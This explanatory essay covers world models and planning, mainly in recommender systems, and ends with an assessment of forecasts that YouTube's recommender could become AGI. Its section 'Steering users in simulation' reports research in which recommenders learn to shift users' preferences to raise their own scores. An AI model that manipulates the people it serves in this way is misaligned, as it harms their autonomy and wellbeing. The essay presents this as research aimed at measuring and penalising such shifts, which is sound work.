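# Which kind of AI system will first model the world and plan better than people?

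## What it means to model the world and plan, and how to compare systems

A world model is whatever in a system lets it predict what will happen next, including what its own actions would cause. Planning is choosing actions by comparing their predicted consequences over several steps. People do both constantly. For example, a cook carrying a full pan of oil expects it to slop and walks more slowly. AI systems now do some of each, in very different ways. Recommender systems predict what people will click, robots predict how objects will move, and assistants built on language models work through long office tasks. Forecasters disagree about which kind of system will first model the world and plan better than people, partly because they define "model" and "plan" differently.

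World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. In an early machine version by Jürgen Schmidhuber, described in *World Models* by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), a control system had an extra module that learned to predict the system's next inputs from its past inputs and actions. Some researchers now use the term only for a learned rule that gives the next state and the reward, while Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, counts any learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told a podcast that a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to the Associated Press (2026), in *‘Godmother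 of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots*. This section's definition is close to LeCun's but also includes systems that take no actions, such as weather models.

### A worked example

Suppose a household robot has two minutes to carry glasses of water to a table. The floor is dry or wet, and each minute the robot can hurry or go slowly. Its world model is a chart with four rows, one for each combination of floor condition and speed.

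| Floor now | Action | Glasses delivered that minute | Floor next minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Hurry | 6 | Dry 50%, wet 50% |
| Dry | Go slowly | 4 | Dry 100% |
| Wet | Hurry | 0 (the robot slips) | Wet 100% |
| Wet | Go slowly | 1 | Wet 100% |

The floor starts dry. In the last minute, the best choice is to hurry if the floor is dry (6 glasses) and go slowly if it is wet (1 glass). We can then work backwards to find the value of each first move. Hurrying first delivers 6 glasses and leaves an even chance of a dry floor, worth 6 more, or a wet one, worth 1 more, for an average of 6 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 9.5 glasses. Going slowly first delivers 4 glasses and keeps the floor dry, for a total of 4 + 6 = 10. The plan with the highest expected total is therefore to go slowly and then hurry.

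A robot that looked only one minute ahead would hurry at once, since 6 is more than 4, and would lose half a glass on average even though every number in its table was correct. The best plan also depends on the probabilities. If hurrying wet the floor only 30% of the time, hurrying first would bring 10.5 glasses and be the better start; at 40%, the two starts are equally good. In a standard classroom example, the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Recycling Robot in Reinforcement Learning*, changing one probability also changes the best action on a low battery from "recharge" to "keep searching".

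The general form, simplified slightly from Zhu's version, is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_g(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The policy π is the rule for choosing actions, and "max" means finding the policy that makes the bracketed quantity largest on average. Steps are numbered by t, starting from 0, and T is the number of steps. At step t the world is in state s<sub>t</sub> (the floor) and the system takes action a<sub>t</sub>. The reward r<sub>g</sub> is the score for that action in that state on task g (glasses delivered), and Σ adds up the scores. The history h<sub>t</sub> is everything the system has observed and done so far. The symbol ~ means "drawn from", p gives the probability of each next state (the table's last column), and 𝔼 is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their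 probability. The world model is the system's estimate of p. Zhu also averages over many environments and tasks, because a generalist system has to work in more than one kitchen. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) adds a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

No system can list every possible plan in a real kitchen, so *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a common shortcut. One component proposes a handful of plans, the world model generates what the agent would see under each, and another component scores the results. The agent acts on the best plan, looks again and repeats. In one test, an agent moved around simulated buildings to identify partly hidden objects. A model that reads images and text was 50% accurate on its own and took 6.2 steps on average. With the best commercial video generator as its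 world model, it was 65% accurate and took 4.1 steps.

### Explicit and implicit world models

An explicit world model, such as the robot's table, is a separate component that the system or an engineer can run forward step by step. An implicit world model is predictive knowledge spread through a network trained for something else, such as copying human movements or continuing a text. This distinction resembles an older one in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error on a numerical reward. Model-based methods learn a world model and use it to choose or practise actions, while model-free methods learn directly which actions lead to high reward.

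It might seem that a model-free system can do without a world model altogether. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that beyond a certain level of competence it cannot. Their method is to give an agent either-or goals and watch which alternative it pursues. Each choice carries information about which alternative was likelier to succeed, and enough choices pin down the probabilities of the environment itself. Take an agent whose success rate is within a fraction δ of the best possible on every goal with up to n sub-goals. The error in a recovered probability P is then at most

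$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a flawless agent (δ = 0) that handles goals of 51 sub-goals, the estimate of a true probability of one half is off by at most 0.1. The longer the tasks an agent can do, the more accurate the model implied by its behaviour must be. But Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, even a perfect one. Such an agent need not have learned them, just as the short-sighted robot above never needs the last column of its table.

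The proof covers finite worlds that the agent observes in full. It shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent plans with it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden worlds and to agents that act partly at random, though the model recovered from a randomised agent is less accurate. So the lack of a component labelled "world model" is weak evidence that a system has none, at least if the system does well on long tasks.

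### Renderers, simulators and planners

World models also differ in what they produce. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs, divided them into three kinds in the company's June 2026 essay. A renderer produces pixels for people to look at. For example, a video generator can turn a sentence into a drone shot of a city, but the buildings may lose their shape when someone tries to drive between them. A simulator produces the state of the world, meaning its shapes, positions and forces, accurately enough for an architect to take measurements or a robot to practise in it. A planner takes in observations and a goal and produces actions.

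Li's "planner" is broader than planning as defined above. It includes vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements and may never compare possible futures. Li also calls the simulator the most consequential of the three, and her company, World Labs, makes simulators. The division is still useful because "world model" in a product announcement usually means a renderer, while forecasts about planning concern simulators and planners.

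### Good prediction without good planning, and the reverse

Hurricane forecasting shows that an AI system can predict very well without planning. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts at nearly every range, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Local 10 later reported in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that the model was still ahead of the official forecasts and all other public models up to 6 September 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) says the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones, a gain of about a day. But the model has no actions to choose between, so it cannot decide, for example, when to evacuate a town.

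The gap is less obvious in video models, since their makers often do intend them for planning. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 14 of them on 16 measures of video quality. The combined score correlated strongly with human ratings of the videos (0.825, where 1 is a perfect match) but only weakly with success at planning actions (0.360). Six of the models then directed a simulated two-armed robot. The highest success rates, from two different models, were 20% at adjusting a bottle and 35% at pressing a bell. A robot policy trained directly on demonstrations reached 77% and 66%. These figures are rough because they cover only six models and two tasks, and the separate component that converted predicted video into movements may have caused some of the failures. But Zhang and colleagues had already found that good-looking video did not guarantee success, and that how faithfully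 a model responded to the agent's commands mattered more. *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey from August 2026, draws the same conclusion from their work.

A system can also plan well with an inaccurate model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength in chess and Go using a model it had learned itself. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) trained smaller versions and found that the learned model grew less accurate the further ahead it predicted, but that searching over many lines of play made up for much of the error. In the simpler case of the robot with the glasses, the robot would still pick the right plan if it put the chance of a wet floor at 90% instead of the true 50%.

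Pessimistic errors like that one can do harm and can be hard to correct. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes three programs that had learned a route through a maze before a shortcut opened. Two never found the shortcut. Their models didn't contain it, so the more they planned, the less likely they were to try that way. A system tends to correct an over-optimistic model, because it pursues the predicted reward and finds it missing.

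### Why "superhuman" needs a named task

A system is superhuman if it does a stated task better than the best people under stated conditions. The hurricane model meets this definition because it predicts the track of a storm's centre better than the specialists who issue the official forecast. The conditions somewhat favour the specialists, since Google DeepMind says its model helped them forecast Hurricane Melissa in 2025.

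The word tells a reader very little unless the task is named. A system may beat everyone at predicting clicks or playing Go and still be unable to lay a table. Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the Associated Press the example of a coffee mug, which a chatbot cannot pick up. Li wrote in June 2026 that almost all the impressive robot videos of the previous two years came from tightly constrained laboratories, with few objects and short tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, is a much wider standard. A system could become superhuman at some important kind of planning well before anyone builds AGI.

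### Five questions for every candidate

1. What part of the world does it model? Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, separate physical, digital, social and scientific worlds, because models of them fail differently. A bad physical model lets objects pass through each other. A bad model of software predicts a command that does not exist, which anyone can check by running the program. Social prediction is awkward in another way, since people's beliefs about a situation change the situation.

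2. How many steps does it plan? The hurricane model runs days ahead and plans none. Chu and colleagues distinguish one-step prediction from simulation that stays usable over many steps and changes sensibly when the actions change. Small errors accumulate along the way, so skill at one step is poor evidence of skill at fifty.

3. What data and computing power feed it? Li notes that renderers have the internet's video to learn from, while simulators and planners are short of 3D data and robot demonstrations. The kind of data matters as well as the amount: Zhang and colleagues gained more from extra recordings that paired actions with their results than from switching to a better video generator.

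4. Who pays for it to improve? A system with customers gets better whether or not anyone is aiming at general planning ability. By Li's account renderers are the most mature commercially, and planners attract heavy investment on the strength of work they cannot yet do reliably.

5. How does it compare with people? The answer has to name the task, the conditions and the people.

The order in which the candidates arrive matters for safety because preparation probably takes years and differs between kinds of system, so time spent on the wrong one is hard to recover. Engineers can run an explicit world model forward to check where a plan leads before they allow it. If the model is implicit, they first have to extract its predictions. Testing a robot requires rooms, objects and precautions against injury, while studying a recommender requires access to a company's records of its users. Richens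 and colleagues point out that several safety proposals depend on an accurate model of the agent and its surroundings, and that capable agents may well arrive before anyone can build such models. They suggest extracting the model from the agent itself, which they have demonstrated in an artificial world of 20 states and five actions.

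## Recommender systems: what they predict and how far ahead they plan

A recommender system picks a few items, such as videos, posts or adverts, to show a user out of a very large number. It does this by predicting what that user will click, watch, buy or hide. Data for these predictions are plentiful. Meta counts billions of interactions between users and adverts on its apps every day, and each one records what the system showed and how the user responded.

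### From billions of items to one screen

Scoring every item for every visitor would take too long, so large recommenders work in stages. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie et al., 2019) describes the version YouTube ran when it had roughly a billion users and 100 million videos. YouTube's catalogue has since grown to billions of videos, but the stages are much the same.

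1. A candidate generator narrows the catalogue to a few hundred items. It typically turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for every item, and looks up the items whose lists match best.
2. A slower model, the ranker, estimates how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in each of several ways, for example by clicking, commenting or hiding it.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results. This gives one score per item.
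4. The system shows the items in order of score and logs what the user does. The log becomes training data for the next version.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Kunlun*, a paper from Meta, write the second step for clicks as

$$P(y = 1 \mid u, i, S^u) = f(u, i, S^u).$$

Here u is the user, i is the item, S<sup>u</sup> is the list of items the user has interacted with so far, f is the trained network, and y = 1 means a click. The formula has no term for anything that happens after the click.

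Suppose a ranker has two posts to order, a friend's holiday photos and a neighbour's complaint about parking. All the numbers are invented.

| Response | Weight | Holiday photos | Parking complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 6% |
| Comment | 5 | 2% | 8% |
| Hide | −10 | 0.5% | 3% |
| **Score** | | **0.25** | **0.16** |

The photos score 0.20 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 − 0.005 × 10 = 0.25 and rank first. If the company raised the weight on comments from 5 to 10, the photos would score 0.35 and the complaint 0.56, so the complaint would rank first even though the predictions were the same. Better data can improve the probabilities, but it can't determine the weights, which depend on what the company wants.

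*LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another paper from Meta, explains that the probabilities for adverts help to set prices as well as the order. They therefore have to be calibrated: of all the adverts to which the model gives a 2% chance of a click, about 2% should get one. If a shoe shop will pay $40 per sale and its advert has a 0.5% chance of producing one, showing the advert is worth 20 cents. If a café will pay $10 and its advert has a 1.5% chance, showing it is worth 15 cents. If the model wrongly put the café's chance at 2.5%, the café's advert would appear to be worth 25 cents and would win the space.

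### GEM

The Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) is the central model behind adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta describes it as the industry's largest foundation model for recommendation. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. GEM's inputs include a history of the user's activity, which can be thousands of events long, and fixed facts such as the user's age and location and the advert's format.

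GEM has trillions of sparse embedding parameters and billions of dense ones, according to Meta. A parameter is a number that training adjusts. The sparse parameters are stored in tables, where each row is a list of numbers (an embedding) that summarises one user, advert or category. A table of ten billion rows with 100 numbers in each would hold a trillion parameters. These parameters are called "sparse" because each prediction uses only a few of the rows. The dense parameters belong to the neural network that combines those rows, and every prediction uses them. A count in the trillions therefore reflects how many things GEM has embeddings for more than how much computation each prediction takes.

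Meta trains GEM on several thousand GPUs, the chips also used to train language models, and increased its training compute fourfold in twelve months. Over the same period it doubled training efficiency, so the chips now do useful work at 20–25% of their peak rate. Efficient training is difficult partly because users' histories differ so much in length, and padding them all to the same length would waste up to half the computation.

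The reported gains are modest in percentage terms, but the business is very large. Meta credits GEM with 5% more conversions (such as purchases and sign-ups) from adverts on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook's main feed in the second quarter of 2025. In a later post, Meta reports cumulative gains of 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook from its work on activity histories combined with other improvements. These figures probably overlap, so adding them would overstate the total gain.

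GEM passes on what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models, which serve users in its place. One method is distillation, in which a small model trains to match both the recorded outcomes and a large model's predictions. The predictions contain more information than the outcomes. If a user ignored two adverts, the log records the same outcome for both, but GEM might have given one a 4% chance of a click and the other almost none. GEM's predictions go out of date, so Meta adds a small component that corrects them using recent results. The smaller models also reuse some of GEM's internal summaries and parameters.

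### What response time allows

An advert has to appear with the page, whereas a chatbot can take several seconds to answer. Meta puts the limit for adverts at around 100 milliseconds. Its Adaptive Ranking Model, which the company described in March 2026, runs a model with about a trillion parameters within that limit. It sends each request to a model of suitable size and processes the user's history once per request instead of once per advert. The embedding tables are too large for one chip's memory, so the system spreads them over several chips. Since the system launched on Instagram in late 2025, conversions have risen by 3% and the share of adverts clicked by 5% among the users it targets.

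Another solution is to do most of the computation before the user arrives. In Xiong and colleagues' system, a large model processes a user's long history in the background and stores a summary. When the user opens the app, a small ranker combines the summary with the latest actions and the available adverts. The large model uses more than 45 times as much computation on the history as the small one. But it has to summarise the user without information about which adverts will compete, and only about half of any improvement in the large model carries over to the ranker.

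The time limit also restricts how far ahead a recommender can look. With 100 candidates at each step, there are ten billion possible sequences of five recommendations, and a tenth of a second leaves little time to search them the way MuZero searches lines of play in chess. So a recommender that takes the future into account has to learn most of what it needs during training.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how much better a model will get with more computation. Language models have had such laws for years. Recommenders proved harder, partly because they used their hardware badly: Hou and colleagues put typical use at 3–15% of peak capacity, against 40–60% for language models. Their own design, Kunlun, raised the figure from 17% to 37%, and they fitted its performance with

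$$\mathrm{NE}(C) = \mathrm{NE}_0 - \eta \log(C/C_0).$$

C is the computation used, C<sub>0</sub> is a starting amount, and NE<sub>0</sub> is the error at that starting amount. NE, or normalised entropy, measures the error of the predicted probabilities. It equals 1 for a model that predicts the average click rate for everyone, and lower is better. The coefficient η is the rate of improvement, and Kunlun's is about twice that of earlier designs. Because the formula contains a logarithm, each tenfold increase in computation lowers NE by the same amount. If going from 1 unit to 10 lowered it by 0.01, lowering it by another 0.01 would mean going from 10 units to 100.

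Xiong and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that each trained on 30 billion examples. The models improved faster when they received a description of each item's content as well as its identification number. So much money is involved that a 0.02% fall in NE measurably affects Meta's revenue. Xiong and colleagues' full system lowered NE by 0.25% and raised conversions on Facebook's feed and short videos by 4.3%. Clark, in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter on AI research, called the Kunlun result "a scaling law for money" because it lets Meta estimate the return on a larger model before paying for it.

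Meta reports no sign that the improvement is levelling off. It must eventually, because the formula would otherwise lead to an error below zero, and people's choices are presumably somewhat random. More importantly for forecasting, NE measures only the next response. Extending the line implies better predictions of clicks and conversions, but doesn't show whether larger recommenders plan further ahead.

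### Recommenders built on language models

YouTube now builds part of its recommender from Gemini, Google's language model, using a method described in *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first give every video a "semantic ID", a short string of code words computed from its content, so that similar videos get similar strings. They add these code words to Gemini's vocabulary and continue training it on a mixture of viewing histories and video descriptions. Finally, they train it to write the ID of the next video a user will watch, much as it would write the next word. More than 95% of the IDs it writes belong to real videos.

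This puts most of the parameters in the neural network, which holds 90% of them in the new model. In YouTube's previous best retrieval model, the network held only 0.4%, and embedding tables held almost all the rest. When YouTube added the new model's suggestions to the live candidate pool, the click rate on panels of recommendations was 4.96% higher for short videos and 0.76% higher for longer ones than when it gave the old model the same number of extra places. *Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube* (Tandon, 2025) describes adapting Gemini for ranking as well as retrieval.

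A comparison by He and colleagues suggests that recommenders built from a language model inherit little of its general knowledge of the world. They measured how often the video a user actually watched was among the model's first ten suggestions. When trained only on the final task, a network that started from random numbers scored 19%, and one that started from Gemini scored 23%. Adding a middle stage of training on YouTube's own viewing histories and video descriptions raised these scores to 27% and 28%, so with that stage included, Gemini's earlier training added only about one percentage point.

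The models are also small by the standards of language models. The production version uses about 900 million parameters at a time, and a version with 3 billion did no better within the computing budget. He et al. suspect that the larger model was trained on too few examples.

### One step or many

The systems described so far mostly rank items by the predicted immediate response. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Pinterest, states that large recommenders commonly prioritize immediate feedback. Suppose a viewer can start either a ten-minute comedy sketch or the six-minute first episode of a series. After the sketch she usually leaves, so she watches only 2 more minutes on average, while after the episode she watches 9 more. One-step ranking puts the sketch first, by 10 minutes to 6, but ranking by total viewing time puts the episode first, by 15 minutes to 12.

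Reinforcement learning can teach a recommender to make the second comparison. YouTube's system, which one forecast expects to become AGI and critics consider too costly a route, is a well-documented case. Ie and colleagues built a method, SlateQ, that estimates the long-term value of each video on a page. In outline, the value Q of video i for a user in state s is

$$Q(s,i) = r + \gamma^{(t_2-t_1)/c} \sum_{j \in A'} P(j \mid s', A')\, Q(s', j).$$

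The reward r is the engagement with the video itself. The sum covers the videos j on the page A′ that the user sees on the next visit, in a new state s′, and weights each video's long-term value by the chance that the user picks it. The discount factor in front of the sum gets smaller as the time between the visits, t₂ − t₁, gets longer, and c sets the time scale. Because each value includes the values that follow it, effects several visits away can influence today's ranking.

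In a simulation where users didn't choose videos the way SlateQ assumed, ranking by immediate engagement and ranking with versions of SlateQ increased engagement by 2.3% and 4.1–4.8%, respectively, compared with random recommendations. Ie and colleagues then ran SlateQ on a small share of YouTube's traffic for three weeks. Engagement was significantly higher than with the production system, which used the same network structure and inputs but ranked by immediate engagement. This is good evidence that planning beyond the next click increases engagement.

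In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) applied a different kind of reinforcement learning to one of YouTube's candidate generators. The reward for each recommendation was the user's activity over the following 4 to 10 hours. The system could not experiment freely on users, so it learned mainly from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown. Such logs are biased because a video that the old system showed constantly will have collected many clicks even if it was mediocre. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by changing how much each record in the logs counted. If the new system would show a video 2% of the time and the old ones showed it 1% of the time, each record of that video counts double.

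Their best-known figure, a 0.85% rise in viewing time, comes from comparing two versions of the reinforcement learner, not from comparing reinforcement learning with one-step ranking. One of the two versions accounts for users seeing a whole page of videos. The recommender in the newer *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) has the same practical constraint, since it also learns only from recorded sessions, with no access to the live environment.

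Whether any of this is planning depends on how broadly we define planning. SlateQ chooses between actions by their estimated consequences over several steps, but it summarizes each action's consequences in a single learned number and never generates possible futures to examine. The recommender of Chen and colleagues has something closer to a world model, a network that updates a summary of the user's state after each interaction. It uses the summary to pick the next videos, but not to simulate future sessions. Chen and colleagues considered realistic simulation of their users unworkable. A pure one-step ranker, like the short-sighted robot with the glasses, needs no model of how its actions change the world.

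### Steering users in simulation

A recommender that accounts for long-term effects could raise its score by changing its users, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others and some people are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a learning system acts on such an opportunity. They call an incentive "hidden" if the system behaves as though the incentive were absent.

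Krueger and colleagues' simplest test is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now but gains it a whole point in the next round. An agent trained to maximize only its reward in the present round should never cooperate, and with ordinary training the agents almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Many agents now cooperated, even though the scoring of each round hadn't changed, because the outer loop had selected agents whose earlier moves left them better off.

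They repeated the comparison with a simulated news site, where seeing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic and readers who disliked the top article visited less. Over 20 runs, recommenders trained with the outer loop became accurate sooner. They also changed the readers' interests more and altered the mix of readers faster, often until one type of reader dominated. The difference appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Rotating the learners between separate copies of the environment, which had worked as a remedy in the simple game, did not work well here.

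The simulation was built so that articles would change readers, so the result shows what a training method can exploit, not how much real readers change. It is still relevant to real companies, because a platform that tests several versions of a recommender on its users and keeps the most engaging one is also running an outer loop, even if every version ranks items by how likely the user is to click next.

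Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before it goes live. They trained a network on past interactions to estimate a user's preferences and next choice, fed the simulated choice back in as if it had happened, and repeated this for many steps. The result is an explicit world model of the user, which engineers can use to test an unreleased recommender. In tests on simulated users, its forecasts were almost as good as those made with full knowledge of how those users worked.

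Carroll and colleagues also needed a way to tell harmful changes in people's tastes from ordinary ones. They propose judging what a user consumed by the preferences the user would have developed without the recommender, which they approximate by showing random items. In tests, again on simulated users, reinforcement learning pushed preferences towards a single point, and one-step ranking did so to a lesser degree. On the proposed measure, reinforcement learning scored 35% worse than one-step ranking, which scored 40% worse than a recommender penalized for shifting preferences. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate people in practice.

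### Experiments on real feeds

More recent experiments have measured how the order of a feed affects people. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, recruited 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers' software reranked feeds to increase or decrease participants' exposure to them. The reranking changed participants' feelings towards the opposing party by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale, with no detectable difference between the parties.

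In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions on some current issues, but their party allegiance and feelings towards the other side did not shift. Switching the algorithm off did not have a comparable opposite effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards.

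These experiments measured real people, so they show, as the simulations could not, that changing the order of a feed can change attitudes. They do not show that a recommender ranked posts in order to change attitudes. In the first experiment, researchers chose which posts to move. In the second, the recommender could have caused the shift as a side effect of ranking posts by expected engagement, without predicting anyone's future opinions.

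### What is superhuman and what is not shown

Recommenders are superhuman at estimating how likely a given user is to respond to each of hundreds of items. They do this within about a tenth of a second and for billions of users, which nobody could do by hand. When the retrieval model from He and colleagues suggested ten videos from a catalogue of billions, the video that the user went on to watch was among them 28% of the time. Some of that success may be circular, since people tend to watch what YouTube's existing recommender shows them.

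Meta and YouTube test each new model against the previous one, so their results don't show whether a recommender predicts one viewer's choices better than a close friend could with the same list and plenty of time. The friend might well be better at explaining those choices, or at guessing what the viewer would want after losing a job.

There is even less evidence that recommenders plan better than people. The reward in Chen and colleagues' system covers a few hours, and Ie and colleagues' live test compared their system with a one-step ranker. A fair comparison with people would need a goal that takes many steps, such as preparing beginners to follow a statistics course. Experienced teachers would choose videos for one group, and the recommender would choose for another. To show that a recommender steers people deliberately, researchers would also have to find a forecast inside the system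 of how people would change, made before they changed, and show that it affected what the system recommended.

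## The argument that a recommender system would get there first

Today's recommenders look only a short way ahead, but a few researchers think that one could grow into a general planner. Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who works on AI safety and makes science videos for YouTube, made the boldest forecast. Adam Shimi reported in *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, a forum post from early 2021, that Hoang saw a high probability that YouTube's recommendation algorithm would reach AGI within about ten years. Shimi had at first dismissed the idea, but after talking to Hoang he thought it plausible enough to discuss, though less likely than Hoang did.

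### The premises

Put together from both men's posts, the argument runs as follows.

1. Recommenders learn from an enormous record of human behaviour. Hoang (2021), in *Pathways*, points out that Google's algorithms follow people's habits through its search engine, email, maps and phone keyboard as well as through YouTube.
2. They get constant feedback. By YouTube's own figures, which Shimi treats with caution, two billion people watched a billion hours a day, and 70% of that viewing came from recommendations. Each recommendation is a small experiment, and the result often arrives within minutes.
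3. Better predictions bring in money, which pays for more computers and researchers. Vendrov and Nixon (2019), in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, describe thousands of engineers and a significant fraction of the world's computing power at work on measures such as clicks and time spent.
4. Videos contain much of what people know. Users upload 500 hours of video a minute, or about 82 years' worth a day, in which people cook, argue, repair engines and explain physics. Some of the videos are about YouTube, so a system that understood them could also learn about its own situation.
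5. Beyond some point, the best way to predict and hold viewers is to model the world they live in and to plan several steps ahead.

The first four premises are largely true. The argument depends mostly on the fifth, which is much less certain. Shimi concludes only that, if bigger models are enough for AGI, YouTube's engineers have the means to build it.

Hoang thinks that what matters is how well a system models the world and plans for the long term, and that having a body is not very relevant. He argues that YouTube's algorithm is already quite general because it handles sound, images, text, captions, translation and recommendations. But he is treating everything YouTube runs as one system, and the program that writes captions may have little in common with the one that picks the next video.

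When readers doubted that a recommender could become AGI, Hoang asked whether they rejected the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. A doubter can accept the thesis, because it implies that a brilliant planner could have viewing time as its only goal, but not that training a system to increase viewing time will produce such a planner.

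A recommender also has a narrow range of actions. One reader asked Shimi how much it matters that YouTube's system can't improve its own design and can only recommend existing videos. Shimi thought progress in language models had made self-improvement look less necessary for AGI. On the limited choice of videos, he passed on Hoang's answer that YouTube has so many videos that one will be close to almost any broad request, such as "someone arguing against Thomas Kuhn". That answer works for persuading or teaching people, but a catalogue of videos is not much use for writing a program or running a laboratory.

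### The odds, and where things stand

The ten-year forecast from early 2021 is still open, since it runs until early 2031. Hoang gave more precise odds in September 2021, after Google announced that it was developing a "general purpose intelligence system" called Pathways. He put the chance that a recommendation algorithm can become AGI at 99%, the chance of human-level AI by 2025 at 40%, and the chance that Google would develop the first AGI at 20%. Because Google owns YouTube, these odds put the chance that YouTube's recommender would be the first AGI at 20% or less. Hoang thought a recommender would probably get there soon, but that doesn't mean it would probably get there first.

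Twelve people, including Hoang, answered his question about whether a recommender can become AGI. Seven put the probability at 15% or less, and the other five put it at 95% or more. The question didn't specify a date, so some may have been judging whether it was possible in principle and others whether it was likely.

Human-level AI did not arrive by the end of 2025, but a 40% forecast easily allows for that. The development of YouTube's recommender is better evidence. Its task is still to choose the next video, but YouTube now builds part of it from Gemini, a language model that Google trained for other purposes. Any general knowledge that part has therefore comes mostly from Gemini.

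Hoang had also based the argument on model size. Google had published a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the largest models were growing about tenfold a year, and the human brain has hundreds of trillions of synapses. One reader replied that people used to compare the brain with computers' memory, and then with their speed, and that comparing it with parameters was probably just as misleading. The comparison is especially weak for recommenders, since most of the parameters in a system like Meta's GEM are entries in lookup tables.

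### Does predicting views teach a system to plan?

In another reply to Hoang's post, a commenter disputed the fifth premise, arguing that training on video titles, sources and viewing statistics doesn't reward clever planning in the physical world until the system is already generally intelligent. Someone who watched three bread videos yesterday will probably watch another today, and a recommender can predict that without knowing how bread is made. A good training course would reward small plans early, as when a child stacks two blocks before trying to build a tower.

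The reply's description of the data is now partly out of date, because YouTube's newer model also receives code words computed from each video's content. But these codes are short, and can place a bread video near other bread videos without recording how long to knead the dough.

He and colleagues found that Gemini's earlier training added very little to the final score, which supports the reply. If a large stock of knowledge about the world barely improves recommendations, then trying to improve recommendations puts little pressure on a system to acquire that knowledge. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a much larger recommender might make better use of the knowledge.

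### Would a much larger recommender pay for itself?

A commenter on Shimi's post doubted that YouTube could afford to run an AGI as a recommender. In 2021, GPT-3, then the best-known large language model, cost about 6 cents per 1,000 tokens (pieces of words). The commenter supposed that a powerful AI would cost about 1,000 times as much, or 6 cents per token, while a video's creator earned only 1–3 cents each time someone viewed an advert. Shimi pointed out that the comparison should use YouTube's earnings instead of the creator's, though the commenter assumed YouTube's were at most a few times larger. The price of running a model of a given quality has since fallen a lot, which weakens this version of the objection.

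The commenter then argued more generally that if the recommender's computing costs are within a factor of ten of the revenue it generates, making the model 100 times larger would require revenue to grow roughly 30-fold. Better-targeted adverts seem unlikely to achieve that.

The exact requirement depends on how much of the revenue goes on computing at the start. Call this share c, and assume that costs rise in proportion to the model's size. A model 100 times larger adds 99c to the costs, so it pays only if

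$$\frac{\text{new revenue}}{\text{old revenue}} \ge 1 + 99c.$$

| Computing as a share of revenue now | Revenue must grow to at least |
|---|---|
| 30% | 31 times its present level |
| 10% | 11 times |
| 1% | 2 times |
| 0.1% | 1.1 times |

The 30-fold figure therefore holds only if computing already takes about 30% of revenue. If it takes 0.1%, a 10% rise in revenue is enough. The commenter also became less sure of the argument while writing it out, because GPT-3 was about 100 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and much better.

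Meta's results give a rough idea of how much revenue might grow with training compute. GEM's 5% gain in conversions on Instagram and its fourfold increase in training compute don't measure the same change. But if every fourfold increase in compute raised revenue by 5%, a hundredfold increase, which is a little over three fourfold steps, would raise it by about 18%.

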